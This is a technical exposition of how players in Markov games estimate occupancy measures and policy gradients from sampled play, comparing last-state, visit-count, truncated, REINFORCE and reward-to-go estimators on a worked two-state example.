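# Estimating Policy Gradients from Sampled Play in Markov Games: Bias, Variance and Discounting

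## Markov games and what a player can observe

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several players who act repeatedly in a shared environment that changes with their actions. Researchers use it to study wireless networks, traffic routing and energy markets. It is also the standard model in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several programs can learn to act well by trial and error. Policy gradient methods are a common way to learn in these games. Each player starts with a rule for choosing actions, works out how small changes to the rule would affect its expected reward, and adjusts the rule slightly in the direction of improvement. The gradient is that direction together with its steepness. A player could compute it exactly if it knew the whole game and everyone else's behaviour, but a player who has only seen some play has to estimate it. Errors in the estimate affect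 how fast the players reach an equilibrium, and whether they reach one at all.

### The model

Shapley (1953) introduced Markov games in *Stochastic Games*, and many authors still call them stochastic games. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe them as the first general model of a game that unfolds over time.

A Markov game has n players, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions for each player. At every step t = 0, 1, 2, …, each player sees the current state and picks an action without seeing the others' choices. The state and the joint action (the list of everyone's choices) determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The game is called "Markov" because, given the state and joint action, earlier history has no effect on what comes next. With one player, the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the basic model of single-agent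 reinforcement learning.

A player's policy gives the probability of each of their actions in each state. The policy is stationary, meaning that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the step number or earlier play. Players could use their whole history, but a stationary policy is a table with one number per state and action, and a learning rule can use those numbers directly as the parameters it updates. The players randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

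Player i's value under the joint policy π is its expected discounted total reward:

V_i(π) = E[ r_i,0 + γ r_i,1 + γ² r_i,2 + … ]

The reward r_i,t is what player i receives at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. If no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). This bound is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

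*On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) and *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) use a variant with random stopping. Play ends after each step with some positive probability, and the value is the undiscounted total reward up to that point. If the stopping probability is always 1−γ, play reaches step t with probability γ^t, and the two definitions of value agree.

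For fixed policies, the value of a state is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This recursion, the Bellman equation, gives one linear equation per state, so the values can be computed by hand when there are very few states. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, write the solution as v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r, where P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the given policies and r contains the expected rewards.

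### The stay-or-go game

The example game has two players and two states, s (start) and g. In s, each player picks "stay" or "go", and the game moves to g only if both pick "go". It then remains in g whatever the players do. Each player receives a reward of 1 for every step in g and 0 otherwise. In s, player 1 picks "go" with probability p and player 2 with probability q. The discount factor is 0.9 and p = q = 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

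From g the value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) = 10. From s the first step pays nothing, and then the game is in g with probability pq and still in s otherwise, so

V(s) = γ [ pq · 1/(1−γ) + (1−pq) · V(s) ].

Collecting the V(s) terms on the left gives V(s) · (1−γ+γpq) = γpq/(1−γ), which rearranges to

V(s) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ+γpq) = 10 − 3.08 = 6.92.

The subtracted term is the expected discounted number of steps spent in s, an example of an occupancy measure. The players would collect 10 if they began in g, and they lose one discounted unit for each step they wait in s.

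Player 1's gradient is the derivative of V(s) with respect to p. Only the second term contains p, so

∂V/∂p = γq/(1−γ+γpq)² = 0.45/0.1056 = 4.26.

If player 1 raised p from 0.50 to 0.51, its value would rise by about 0.04. Player 2's value would rise by the same amount, because both players receive the same rewards. Player 2's gradient with respect to q is also 4.26. The figures 6.92 and 4.26 are exact up to rounding, so they are useful targets for judging an estimator.

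### Nash equilibrium and the Nash gap

With several players there is in general no single best joint policy, because each player's best choice depends on the others'. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap measures the distance from that goal:

Gap(π) = max over players i, and over policies π_i′ of player i, of [ V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π) ]

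The symbol π_−i stands for the policies of all players except i. The gap is never negative, it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and a joint policy with gap at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The definition considers only stationary deviations, but allowing non-stationary ones would not change the gap. As Donmez and colleagues point out, once the others play fixed stationary policies, the remaining player faces an MDP, which always has a stationary optimal policy.

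In stay-or-go at p = q = 0.5, player 1 does best by always going, which raises its value to 10 − 1/0.55 = 8.18, so the Nash gap is 1.26. Whenever q is above zero, player 1's gradient is positive and its best reply is p = 1. The same holds for player 2 whenever p is above zero. The game therefore has exactly two equilibria, one where both players always go, with value 9, and one where both always stay, with value 0. The gap is zero in the second because neither player can reach g alone, so neither gains by deviating. A zero gap can therefore accompany a poor outcome, because the gap measures only what a player could gain by changing its own policy. The bad equilibrium is fragile, though. At p = q = 0.01 the gap is already 0.82, because even a small chance that the other player will also go makes going worthwhile.

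For a Markov perfect equilibrium, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, require that no player can gain by changing policy alone from any state, not just the starting state. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, prove that the set of Nash equilibria is the same for every starting distribution that gives every state some probability. In stay-or-go, equilibrium from the starting state and Markov perfect equilibrium coincide, because no choice in g affects anything.

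An equilibrium in stationary policies always exists. Shapley proved this for two players with opposed interests, and Arlington Fink extended it in 1964 to any number of players with any rewards. Deng and colleagues show that computing an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is complete for PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Finding an equilibrium is already in PPAD for one-shot games with two players. Most convergence guarantees for learning players therefore concern special kinds of game. Stay-or-go belongs to one of the most tractable kinds, the Markov potential games, in which a player's gain from changing its own policy equals the change in one function shared by all players.

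### What an independent learner sees

In independent learning, each player sees only the state, its own action and its own reward. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, gives each player a record of all past states, its own past actions and costs, and the current state. Etesami minimises costs where others maximise rewards, which only flips signs. The player does not see the others' actions, and it knows the costs it has incurred but not its own cost function. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call such learning "radically uncoupled" and also rule out communication and shared random numbers.

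Players with unlimited memory could obey these rules while defeating their purpose. Two players might follow a prearranged sequence of actions that lets each reconstruct the whole game, and then solve for an equilibrium in private. Daskalakis and colleagues rule this out by letting each player store only a constant number of past trajectories and parameter vectors, though they concede that the restriction is hard to make precise. Their method still needs a little coordination, because the players must agree beforehand which of them will learn faster.

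In all of these set-ups, the players see the true state. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) instead give each player only noisy observations of its own part of the state. A player's best action may then depend on everything it has observed. To make the problem tractable, they use policies that depend only on a fixed number of recent steps, assuming that older information loses its relevance exponentially fast.

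In stay-or-go, if player 1 goes and the game stays in s, player 1 can infer that player 2 stayed. If player 1 stays, it learns nothing about player 2. Over many rounds it can learn that "go" leads to g about half the time, but to player 1 this is a fact about the environment, no different from randomness in the transitions.

This view is mathematically sound as long as the other players' policies stay fixed. Averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over their random actions then gives an ordinary MDP for one player. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls this the player's "averaged" MDP and derives the policy gradient from it. When the action probabilities themselves are the parameters, the derivative with respect to an action's probability in a state is the discounted number of visits to that state times the action's averaged value.

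For player 1, the value of "go" in s is 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.92) = 7.62, and the value of "stay" is 0.9 × 6.92 = 6.23. Multiplying each by the 3.08 discounted visits gives derivatives of 23.43 and 19.17. Raising p lowers the probability of "stay" by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to p is the difference, 4.26, which matches the direct calculation.

But the other players' policies do change, because those players are learning too. Suppose player 2 moves from q = 0.5 to q = 0.8 while player 1 keeps p = 0.5. Player 1's true gradient drops from 4.26 to 3.40, although the rules of the game are the same. Donmez and colleagues warn that treating such a changing environment as stationary can make learning unstable, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that independent algorithms can fail to converge even on simple tasks.

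### Bias, variance and noise

An estimator is a rule that turns observed play into a guess at an unknown quantity. The quantity is a fixed number or vector, but the guess is random because the play is random. The estimator's bias is the average guess, taken over all the play that might have occurred, minus the true quantity. Its variance is the average squared distance between the guess and the average guess. For a vector, this is the sum of the variances of its components.

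Giannou and colleagues apply these ideas to gradients by splitting every estimate into

estimated gradient = true gradient + b + U.

The systematic error b is the bias, and U is noise whose average is zero. Both refer to the policies that the players are using at that moment, so they can change from one update to the next. The mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, is then the average of ‖b + U‖². Expanding the square gives ‖b‖², the average of ‖U‖², and a cross term 2⟨b, U⟩. Since b is fixed and U averages to zero, the cross term averages to zero as well, leaving

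mean squared error = squared bias + variance.

Estimating the value of stay-or-go shows how bias and variance differ. Player 1 can estimate the value by playing one run and adding up its discounted rewards. The total is 9 if both players go at once and 5.9 if they reach g only at step 5. The average over all runs is exactly 6.92, so this estimator has no bias, but its variance is 3.66. A rule that always answers 5, the midpoint between the lowest and highest conceivable values, has no variance, but its bias is −1.92 and its mean squared error is 3.70. The two methods therefore have about the same error on a single run. Averaging 100 independent runs reduces the first estimator's mean squared error to 0.04, while the constant rule's remains 3.70.

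The errors in a player's gradient estimates depend on what the player can observe. Giannou and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the easiest, players know the game and each other's policies, so their gradients are exact. In the second, an outside source supplies noisy but unbiased gradients. In the third, players have only the rewards they receive and must estimate the gradient from a recorded trajectory, as independent learners do.

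During learning, unbiased noise pushes the policy in different directions on different updates, so much of it cancels over many small steps, while a persistent bias pushes the same way every time. Old data can cause such a bias. If player 1 keeps using runs from when player 2 had q = 0.5, after player 2 has moved to 0.8, even a perfectly accurate summary of those runs centres on 4.26, but the correct value is now 3.40. More of the same data would reduce the noise around 4.26 but not the error of 0.86.

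## Estimating how often each state is visited

In stay-or-go, player 1's gradient is the product of the 3.08 discounted visits to s and the difference between the values of "go" and "stay" there. An independent learner knows neither factor. The number of visits is easier to estimate because it involves no rewards, and the gradient estimators use the same ways of sampling it.

### Occupancy, and why values are linear in it

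The occupancy measure λ lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state. For a state x,

λ(x) = P(s_0 = x) + γ P(s_1 = x) + γ² P(s_2 = x) + …

where s_t is the state at step t. The game is always in exactly one state, so step t adds γ^t to the total over all states, and the whole measure sums to 1/(1−γ). The state-action version, λ(x, a), counts only the visits on which the players choose the joint action a, and it equals λ(x) times the probability of a in x.

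In stay-or-go, the game leaves s with probability pq = 0.25 at each step and stays there with probability 0.75. By the value formula, λ(s) is 1/0.325 = 3.08, so λ(g) is the remaining 6.92 of the total of 10.

Multiplying the occupancy measure by 1−γ gives the discounted state distribution, which sums to one (0.31 for s and 0.69 for g). The literature often uses one name for both. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, omit the factor 1−γ, while Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, include it, and both papers call the result the occupancy measure. At γ = 0.9, estimates without the factor are 10 times as large as estimates with it, and their variance is 100 times as large.

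A player's value is a sum over steps of expected discounted rewards. Grouping the terms by state and joint action instead of by step gives

V_i = Σ over x and a of λ(x, a) · r_i(x, a).

The rewards are fixed, so the value is linear in λ. In stay-or-go it is 0 × 3.08 + 1 × 6.92 = 6.92. A single player's value is also linear in that player's own occupancy when the others keep their policies fixed. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) writes this value as the player's state-action occupancy times its rewards, averaged over the other players' actions.

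However, the value is not linear in the policy. With q = 0.5, player 1 gets 0 by always staying and 8.18 by always going, but going with probability p = 0.5 gets 6.92, not the average of 4.09. Averaging the two occupancy measures does give 4.09. The stationary policy with that averaged occupancy goes with probability 0.154. This is below 0.5 because a player who goes with probability 0.5 at each step soon reaches g, while a player who tosses one coin at the start and sticks with the result has a 0.5 chance of staying in s forever.

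### Random stopping

The discounted sum has infinitely many terms, which makes its weights γ^t awkward to sample. Stopping play at random, which some papers build into the game itself, avoids both the infinite sum and the explicit weights. If play ends with probability 1−γ after each step, regardless of what the players have done, it reaches step t with probability γ^t. Let L be the number of steps played.

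Let f be any bounded function of the state and joint action, and add up f over the steps that happen. By independence, the expected contribution of step t is γ^t times the expected value of f at step t in the endless game. Summing over t gives

E[ f(step 0) + … + f(step L−1) ] = Σ over t of γ^t · E[ f(step t) ].

The plain sum on the left therefore has the discounted sum as its mean. We can exchange the sum and the expectation because f is bounded and the weights γ^t have a finite sum. The mean is a player's value when f is that player's reward, and it is λ(x) when f is 1 in state x and 0 elsewhere. When f is 1 everywhere, the mean is the average run length, 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps here.

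The proof requires that the stopping rule not depend on the play. For example, if a player ended each run on reaching g because nothing interesting happens afterwards, they would record no steps there and estimate the occupancy of g as zero.

Stopping has been part of the model since Shapley's original games, which required play to end with probability 1, according to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, an early treatment of games without that requirement. *Simulating Discounted Costs* (Fox and Glynn, 1989) uses stopping only as a computing device. It works in continuous time and lets the discount rate differ between states, so a run ends when its accumulated discount passes a random threshold. *Continuous-time reinforcement learning* (2026) treats runs of random length as the standard way to observe a discounted problem. If the run length is exponentially distributed with rate β and there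 is one observation every η units of time, exp(−βη) takes the place of γ.

### Three estimators from one trajectory

The last-state estimate uses only the final state, s_(L−1), of a randomly stopped episode. It equals 1/(1−γ) if that state is x, and 0 otherwise. The final step is step t with probability (1−γ)γ^t, so the final state is x with probability (1−γ)λ(x), and the estimate has expected value λ(x).

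The final state is an exact draw from the discounted state distribution. In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) use this to pick the state and action at which they evaluate a gradient. *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (2025) instead keeps the last two states, which gives a draw from the occupancy of transitions.

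In stay-or-go the record is 10 with probability 0.308 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 10² × 0.308 × 0.692 = 21.3.

Two mistakes are easy to make here. The first is to omit the scale factor. Barakat and colleagues' printed procedure does this, returning 1 or 0 with mean 0.31, although their own definition of occupancy gives 3.08. The second is to start counting from the wrong step. Some software draws geometric variables starting from 1 and some from 0. If a player uses a draw starting from 1 as the index of the final step, it never records step 0, and its estimate for s centres on 2.31 instead of 3.08.

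**Visit count.** This estimator stops play at random and counts every visit to x. The proof above covers it directly. In stay-or-go, each visit to s is followed by another if play both survives and stays in s, which has probability 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The count is therefore a geometric variable starting at 1, with mean 1/0.325 = 3.08 and variance 0.675/0.325² = 6.39.

The discount-weighted count adds γ^t for each visit to x at step t, with each run cut at a fixed length H. Without the cut, its mean is λ(x) by definition. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this, and also that the average over independent runs converges to the true occupancy as the number of runs grows. The dependence between visits within a run affects only the variance.

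Let W be the number of steps the game spends in s. The uncut estimate is 1 + γ + … + γ^(W−1) = (1−γ^W)/(1−γ), so its variance is 100 times the variance of γ^W. Since W = k with probability 0.25 × 0.75^(k−1),

E[γ^W] = 0.25 × 0.9/(1 − 0.675) = 0.6923

E[γ^(2W)] = 0.25 × 0.81/(1 − 0.6075) = 0.5159

The variance of γ^W is 0.5159 − 0.6923² = 0.0366, so the variance of the estimate is 3.66. The discounted total reward from a single run has the same variance, because in this game it equals 10 minus the weighted count for s.

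### Where the extra variance comes from

If a run spends three steps in s and then moves to g, the weighted count for s is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Under random stopping, the visit count is 1 with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.09 and 3 with probability 0.81, which averages 2.71. The last-state record is 10 with probability 0.271 and 0 otherwise, which also averages 2.71.

For every sequence of states, averaging either stopped estimator over the stopping time alone gives the weighted count. Fox and Glynn prove this for the stopped sum and conclude that stopping can only add variance. The total variance is the variance of the weighted count plus the variance from the stopping time. For s, the stopping time contributes 2.73 for the visit count and 17.64 for the last-state estimator, which uses only one state.

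For g the order reverses, and counting every visit has a higher variance than keeping only the last state. With probability 0.692, play reaches g before stopping, and the number of visits is then geometric with mean 10 and mean square 190. The variance of the count is therefore 0.692 × 190 − 6.92² = 83.6, against 21.3 for the last-state estimator.

A general comparison explains the reversal. Let R be the expected discounted number of visits to x for a game that starts in x. The mean square of the visit count is λ(x)(2R−1), because each visit pairs once with itself and twice with each later visit. The mean square of the last-state record is λ(x)/(1−γ). So counting all visits is better only when 2R−1 is below 1/(1−γ). Here that threshold is 10, so counting is better for s, where 2R−1 is 5.15, and worse for g, where it is 19. Counting works badly for states in which the game tends to remain,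 because the count then mostly measures how long the run lasted.

This also affects value estimates. In stay-or-go, the undiscounted total reward is the number of steps spent in g. If the game ends at random, this total has variance 83.6. If the game is endless and rewards are discounted, the discounted total has variance 3.66. The two games have the same value and the same equilibria, but the one that ends at random is much noisier to learn from.

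Stopping and weighting can also be combined. If play survives each step with probability √γ and a visit at step t is weighted by √γ^t, the probability of reaching step t times the weight is still γ^t, so the estimate is still unbiased. Zhang and colleagues use this combination for action values because it keeps the total below a fixed bound. In stay-or-go the bound is 19.5, which is also the average run length, and the variance is 4.86 for s and 29.2 for g.

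### What truncation leaves out

The weighted count needs a cut at some length H, and the cut introduces a bias. The steps from H onwards carry a total weight of

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1−γ).

Each of these steps would have been a visit to some state, so in every run the sum of the estimates over all states is too low by exactly this amount. In Wolf and colleagues' normalised units, the shortfall is γ^H.

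Stopping at H = 20 loses 0.1216/0.1 = 1.22 of the 10 total discounted visits. The game is rarely in s after 20 steps, so s loses only 0.675^20/0.325 = 0.0012 and g loses the other 1.21. The estimate for s is therefore almost unbiased, while the estimate for g averages 5.71 instead of 6.92. Because g is the only state that gives a reward, the value estimate is also too low by 1.21 on average, and more runs do not reduce this bias.

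Dividing all the estimates by 1−γ^H makes them sum to 10 again, but it distributes the missing weight in proportion to the visits already recorded, when nearly all of that weight belongs to g. The estimates for g and s then centre on 6.50 and 3.50 respectively, so each is wrong by 0.42.

The missing weight shrinks quickly as the run gets longer. To bring it below δ, H must be at least ln(1/(δ(1−γ)))/ln(1/γ). For δ = 0.01, this is 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and 917 steps at γ = 0.99. Each further factor of ten in accuracy takes only 22 more steps at γ = 0.9. For this reason, Barakat and colleagues, who consider both a truncated weighted count and a last-state estimator, note that their convergence result is the same with either.

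### Comparing the estimators at equal cost

A randomly stopped run lasts 10 steps on average at γ = 0.9, but about half of all runs end within seven steps, and one in 200 goes beyond 50. A truncated run always lasts H steps. A fair comparison has to account for the number of steps. Fox and Glynn rank unbiased estimators by expected time per run multiplied by variance per run, where lower is better. For truncated runs, they add the squared bias to the error.

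The table shows how this applies to stay-or-go. The last column gives the approximate mean squared error for g when a player samples 1,000 steps in total, enough for about 100 stopped runs or 50 truncated runs of length 20.

| Estimator | Mean steps per run | Variance for s | Variance for g | Bias for g | Error for g after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | 10 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
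| Visit count | 10 | 6.39 | 83.6 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Weighted, H = 20 | 20 | 3.65 | 3.65 | −1.21 | 1.55 |
| Weighted, H = 41 | 41 | 3.66 | 3.66 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Weighted, H = 66 | 66 | 3.66 | 3.66 | −0.01 | 0.24 |

With a well-chosen H, the weighted count has the lowest error for g at this budget. The best H depends on the budget, because a larger budget reduces the variance but not the bias. Fox and Glynn show that the best H grows with the logarithm of the budget. The error of the truncated estimator then falls slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the budget, the rate that random stopping achieves. In stay-or-go, the last-state estimator and the best weighted count have nearly the same error at 10,000 steps. At 100,000 steps, the last-state estimator's mean squared error is about 14% lower, even though each of its runs is nearly six times as noisy.

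The best H also depends on quantities that a learner does not know. Fox and Glynn's analysis suggests erring toward a larger H, because too large an H makes the estimate worse by a constant factor, while with too small an H the bias eventually dominates. *Optimal unbiased estimation for expected cumulative discounted cost* (2020) analyzes more generally when a random run length is preferable to a fixed one, based on the same tradeoff between bias and variance.

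### What one player can estimate alone

All three estimators use only the state and the discount factor, so an independent learner can apply them on its own. It can also estimate its state-action occupancy, meaning how often it takes each of its actions in each state. For player 1 in s, this is 1.54 for "go" and 1.54 for "stay". Player 1 can estimate these values by counting its actions, but because it knows its own policy, it can get lower variance by estimating λ(s) and multiplying by p. With the last-state estimator, counting "go" directly has variance 13.0, while multiplying has variance 21.3/4 = 5.3.

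The players need to coordinate restarts. Each could privately draw its own stopping time and ignore later steps, but the game cannot leave g without a restart, so it must return to s before anyone can learn more about s. If two players draw separate stopping times and the run lasts until the later one, it averages 14.7 steps instead of 10. All players must also keep their policies fixed until the run ends, or the visits will come from a mixture of policies.

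A player cannot estimate the joint state-action occupancy from its own record, because the occupancy depends on actions the player never sees. In stay-or-go, the discounted number of times that player 1 goes and player 2 stays in s is 3.08 × 0.25 = 0.77. Suppose that in a second game player 2 always goes, and the move to g succeeds only half the time when both go. Player 1 sees the same states with the same probabilities in both games, but this joint occupancy is 0 in the second because player 2 never stays. So no estimate player 1 computes from its own record can be right in both games, however many runs it collects.

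For ordinary rewards this ignorance causes no bias, because the rewards player 1 receives already average over player 2's actions. It does cause bias when an algorithm adds a term that depends on another player's visits. Kalogiannis and colleagues study a team playing against one adversary and stabilise learning with a small penalty on the adversary's occupancy measure. The adversary can estimate that measure from its own trajectories, but the team members cannot see its actions, so their gradients omit the penalty's contribution. Keeping the penalty small limits the resulting error. The same difficulty arises for two opposed players in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025), where each player must work with an inexact estimate of its own gradient unless the players reveal their policies to each other.

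## Estimating a player's policy gradient from one trajectory

Any player can compute an unbiased estimate of its whole gradient from a single trajectory, using only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. Player 1 therefore does not have to estimate the two factors of its gradient, visits and action values, separately.

### The score identity

Let player i's policy π_i depend on a vector of parameters θ_i, and write ∇_i for the gradient with respect to θ_i. The score at step t is

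z_t = ∇_i log π_i(a_i,t | s_t),

where a_i,t is the action that player i took. In stay-or-go, take p as player 1's parameter. The score of "go" is 1/p = 2, and the score of "stay" is −1/(1−p) = −2.

Under random stopping, player i's value is the mean of its undiscounted total reward R_i(τ) over trajectories τ. A trajectory of L steps has a probability made up of four kinds of factor:

- the probability of the starting state;
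- for each step, the probability that each player's policy gave to the action it took;
- for each step but the last, the probability of the transition that followed;
- the stopping probabilities, γ for each step that play survived and 1−γ for the last.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) writes this product for n players, without the stopping factors, and then gives the estimator for one player.

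The value is the sum of P(τ) R_i(τ) over all trajectories. Changing θ_i changes how likely a trajectory is, but not the rewards recorded in it, so the gradient is the sum of ∇_i P(τ) R_i(τ). A player cannot estimate that sum directly by playing, because ∇_i P(τ) is not a probability. However, the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇_i P(τ) = P(τ) ∇_i log P(τ), and therefore

∇_i V_i = Σ over τ of P(τ) · ∇_i log P(τ) · R_i(τ) = E[ R_i(τ) · ∇_i log P(τ) ].

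This is the score identity. Its right-hand side is an average over play, which a player can sample.

The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, with one term for each factor. The starting probability, the transition probabilities, the stopping probabilities and the other players' action probabilities do not contain θ_i, so their gradients are zero. Only player i's own terms remain:

∇_i log P(τ) = z_0 + z_1 + … + z_(L−1).

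The transitions and the other players' policies still affect the average, because they determine how often each trajectory occurs. Player i does not need to know them, because trajectories sampled from play already occur with those frequencies.

The argument assumes that players randomise independently given the state, which *Zero Collapse* (2026) states as a condition for splitting the gradient by player. It also assumes that no other player's policy depends on θ_i. The second assumption fails in *Almost Sure Convergence of Networked Policy Gradient over Time-Varying Networks* (Aydın and Eksin, 2024), where players exchange parameters over a network and condition their policies on one another's. Player i's gradient then includes the other players' scores, and player i must observe the joint action to compute them.

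### The policy gradient theorem

The score identity credits every action with the whole reward of the run, including rewards that came before it. To remove these, note that the score has mean zero in every state:

Σ over a of π_i(a|x) ∇_i log π_i(a|x) = ∇_i Σ over a of π_i(a|x) = ∇_i 1 = 0.

Once play has reached s_t, the earlier rewards are fixed, so their product with z_t also averages to zero. That leaves the rewards from step t onwards. Let Q_i(x, a) be the expected discounted reward of player i when it takes action a in state x and everyone follows their policies otherwise. This is the averaged action value, or Q-value. The rewards from step t onwards then contribute γ^t Q_i(s_t, a_i,t) on average, and grouping the steps by state gives the policy gradient theorem for one player of a Markov game:

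∇_i V_i = Σ over x of λ(x) · Σ over a of ∇_i π_i(a|x) · Q_i(x, a).

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) instead derives the theorem by differentiating the Bellman equation, for players who also give weight to one another's values. The rewards, the transitions and the other policies do not depend on θ_i, so the gradient of a state's value is an immediate part plus γ times the expected gradient at the next state. In s the immediate part is the difference in Q-values, 7.615 − 6.231 = 1.385. The game stays in s with probability 0.75, and the gradient in g is zero, so the gradient G in s satisfies G = 1.385 + 0.675 G, which gives 4.26 again.

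Most of the estimators below come from single-agent research. They carry over to games because, as Yorulmaz and colleagues note, a player's values in its averaged MDP are the same as in the game.

### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992, for tasks that end and restart. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, brought gradient-based search of this kind to games early on, for players with identical payoffs, and tested it on a small simulated soccer game. Giannou and colleagues use REINFORCE for any number of players with any rewards. For player i the algorithm is:

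1. All players fix their policies and play until the run stops at random.
2. Player i adds up its own rewards.
3. Player i adds up its own scores.
4. The estimate is the product of the two sums.

Every player can estimate their own gradient this way from the same run. Suppose player 1 plays "go", "stay", "go" in s, the game then moves to g, and the run stops after five steps there. The scores add up to 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 and the rewards to 5, so the estimate is 2 × 5 = 10.

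The average over all runs is 4.26, but single runs scatter widely around it. Let W again be the number of steps that the game would spend in s if play never stopped. On the last of these steps both players went, so player 1's score is 2. On each of the m = W − 1 earlier steps at least one player stayed, and player 1 went with probability 1/3. Given W, the sum of the scores therefore has mean 2 − 2m/3 and mean square 4 + 8m/9 + 4m²/9. Play survives long enough to reach g with probability γ^W, and the number of steps there then has mean 10 and mean square 190. Averaging over W gives

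mean = 10 · E[γ^W (2 − 2m/3)] = 4.26

variance = 190 · E[γ^W (4 + 8m/9 + 4m²/9)] − 4.26² = 190 × 7.34 − 18.2 ≈ 1,377.

The standard deviation is 37, almost nine times the quantity being estimated.

Much of this noise comes from the stopping time. If play never stops and player 1 discounts its rewards instead, the total reward is exactly 10γ^W. The mean stays at 4.26, and the variance becomes

100 · E[γ^(2W) (4 + 8m/9 + 4m²/9)] − 4.26² = 100 × 4.23 − 18.2 ≈ 405.

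### Reward-to-go

The reward-to-go estimator puts the argument about earlier rewards to use and credits each action only with the rewards that follow it. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, give it in a form suited to random stopping, which a player can compute as it plays:

1. Start with a running score sum Z = 0 and an estimate of 0.
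2. At each step, add the score of the action just taken to Z. Then add the step's reward times Z to the estimate.
3. When the run stops, return the estimate.

Each reward multiplies the scores of all actions up to its step or, equivalently, each action's score multiplies the sum of rewards from that action's step on. With trajectories of fixed length, the player weights the reward at step t by γ^t. Kalogiannis and colleagues have both players of a zero-sum game compute this weighted version from the same trajectory. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (Xu, Gao and Gu, 2019) compares REINFORCE with both forms of the reward-to-go estimator. All three are unbiased for the gradient of the expected reward collected within the trajectory, but REINFORCE's variance can grow with trajectory length, while the variance of reward-to-go stays bounded.

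REINFORCE and reward-to-go give identical estimates for the parameter p, because every reward comes after every action in s. They differ if player 1 also learns a second parameter, its probability of "go" in g, which is currently 0.5. The true gradient for this parameter is zero, since actions in g have no effect. With random stopping, the variance of its estimate is about 15,000 for REINFORCE and about 5,260 for reward-to-go. With discount weights and a fixed length, REINFORCE's variance eventually grows by about 206 with every extra step, while reward-to-go's levels off near 1,090.

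*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (Cesani, Papini and Restelli, 2026) bounds the variance of reward-to-go with random stopping by 4R²C²/(1−γ)³, where R is the largest reward and C is the largest length of a score vector. In stay-or-go the bound is 16,000, and the actual variance for both parameters together is about 6,640.

GPOMDP was originally the name of a somewhat different algorithm, which Baxter and Bartlett used in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* to estimate the gradient of the long-run average reward per step from one endless run. The algorithm multiplies its running sum of scores by a factor β at every step, so old actions gradually lose credit, which biases the estimate. The bias is at most a constant times (1−β) times the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process.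 Raising β towards 1 lowers the bias and raises the variance. In a discounted game, the weight γ^t causes no bias because it is part of the value that players want to maximise.

REINFORCE can be biased under direct parameterisation, where each action probability is its own parameter. The score then has the entry 1/π_i(a|x) for the action taken and 0 for the others. Each entry for the current state averages 1 instead of 0, so earlier rewards no longer cancel. In state g, REINFORCE averages 131.5 for both "go" and "stay", whereas visits times Q-value is 69.2 for both. This surplus is the same for every action in a state, so it disappears when the player projects its updated parameters back onto valid probabilities. Only differences between actions affect the update, and both methods estimate these correctly on average.

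### Two random horizons

Zhang and colleagues estimate the terms of the policy gradient theorem separately. They draw a state from the discounted state distribution, as the last-state estimator does, and then estimate the Q-value of the action taken there:

1. Draw T, which equals t with probability (1−γ)γ^t. Play to step T and note the score z_T of the action taken there.
2. Draw T′, which equals t with probability (1−√γ)γ^(t/2). Play T′ more steps.
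3. Add up the rewards from step T onwards, weighting the reward t steps after T by γ^(t/2). Call the sum Q̂.
4. Return Q̂ · z_T / (1−γ).

Player i collects the reward t steps after T only if T′ ≥ t, which has probability γ^(t/2), and weights it by γ^(t/2). These multiply to γ^t, so summing over t gives the Q-value in expectation, and Q̂ is unbiased. The first stage selects step t with probability (1−γ)γ^t, and dividing by 1−γ leaves the weight γ^t in the theorem.

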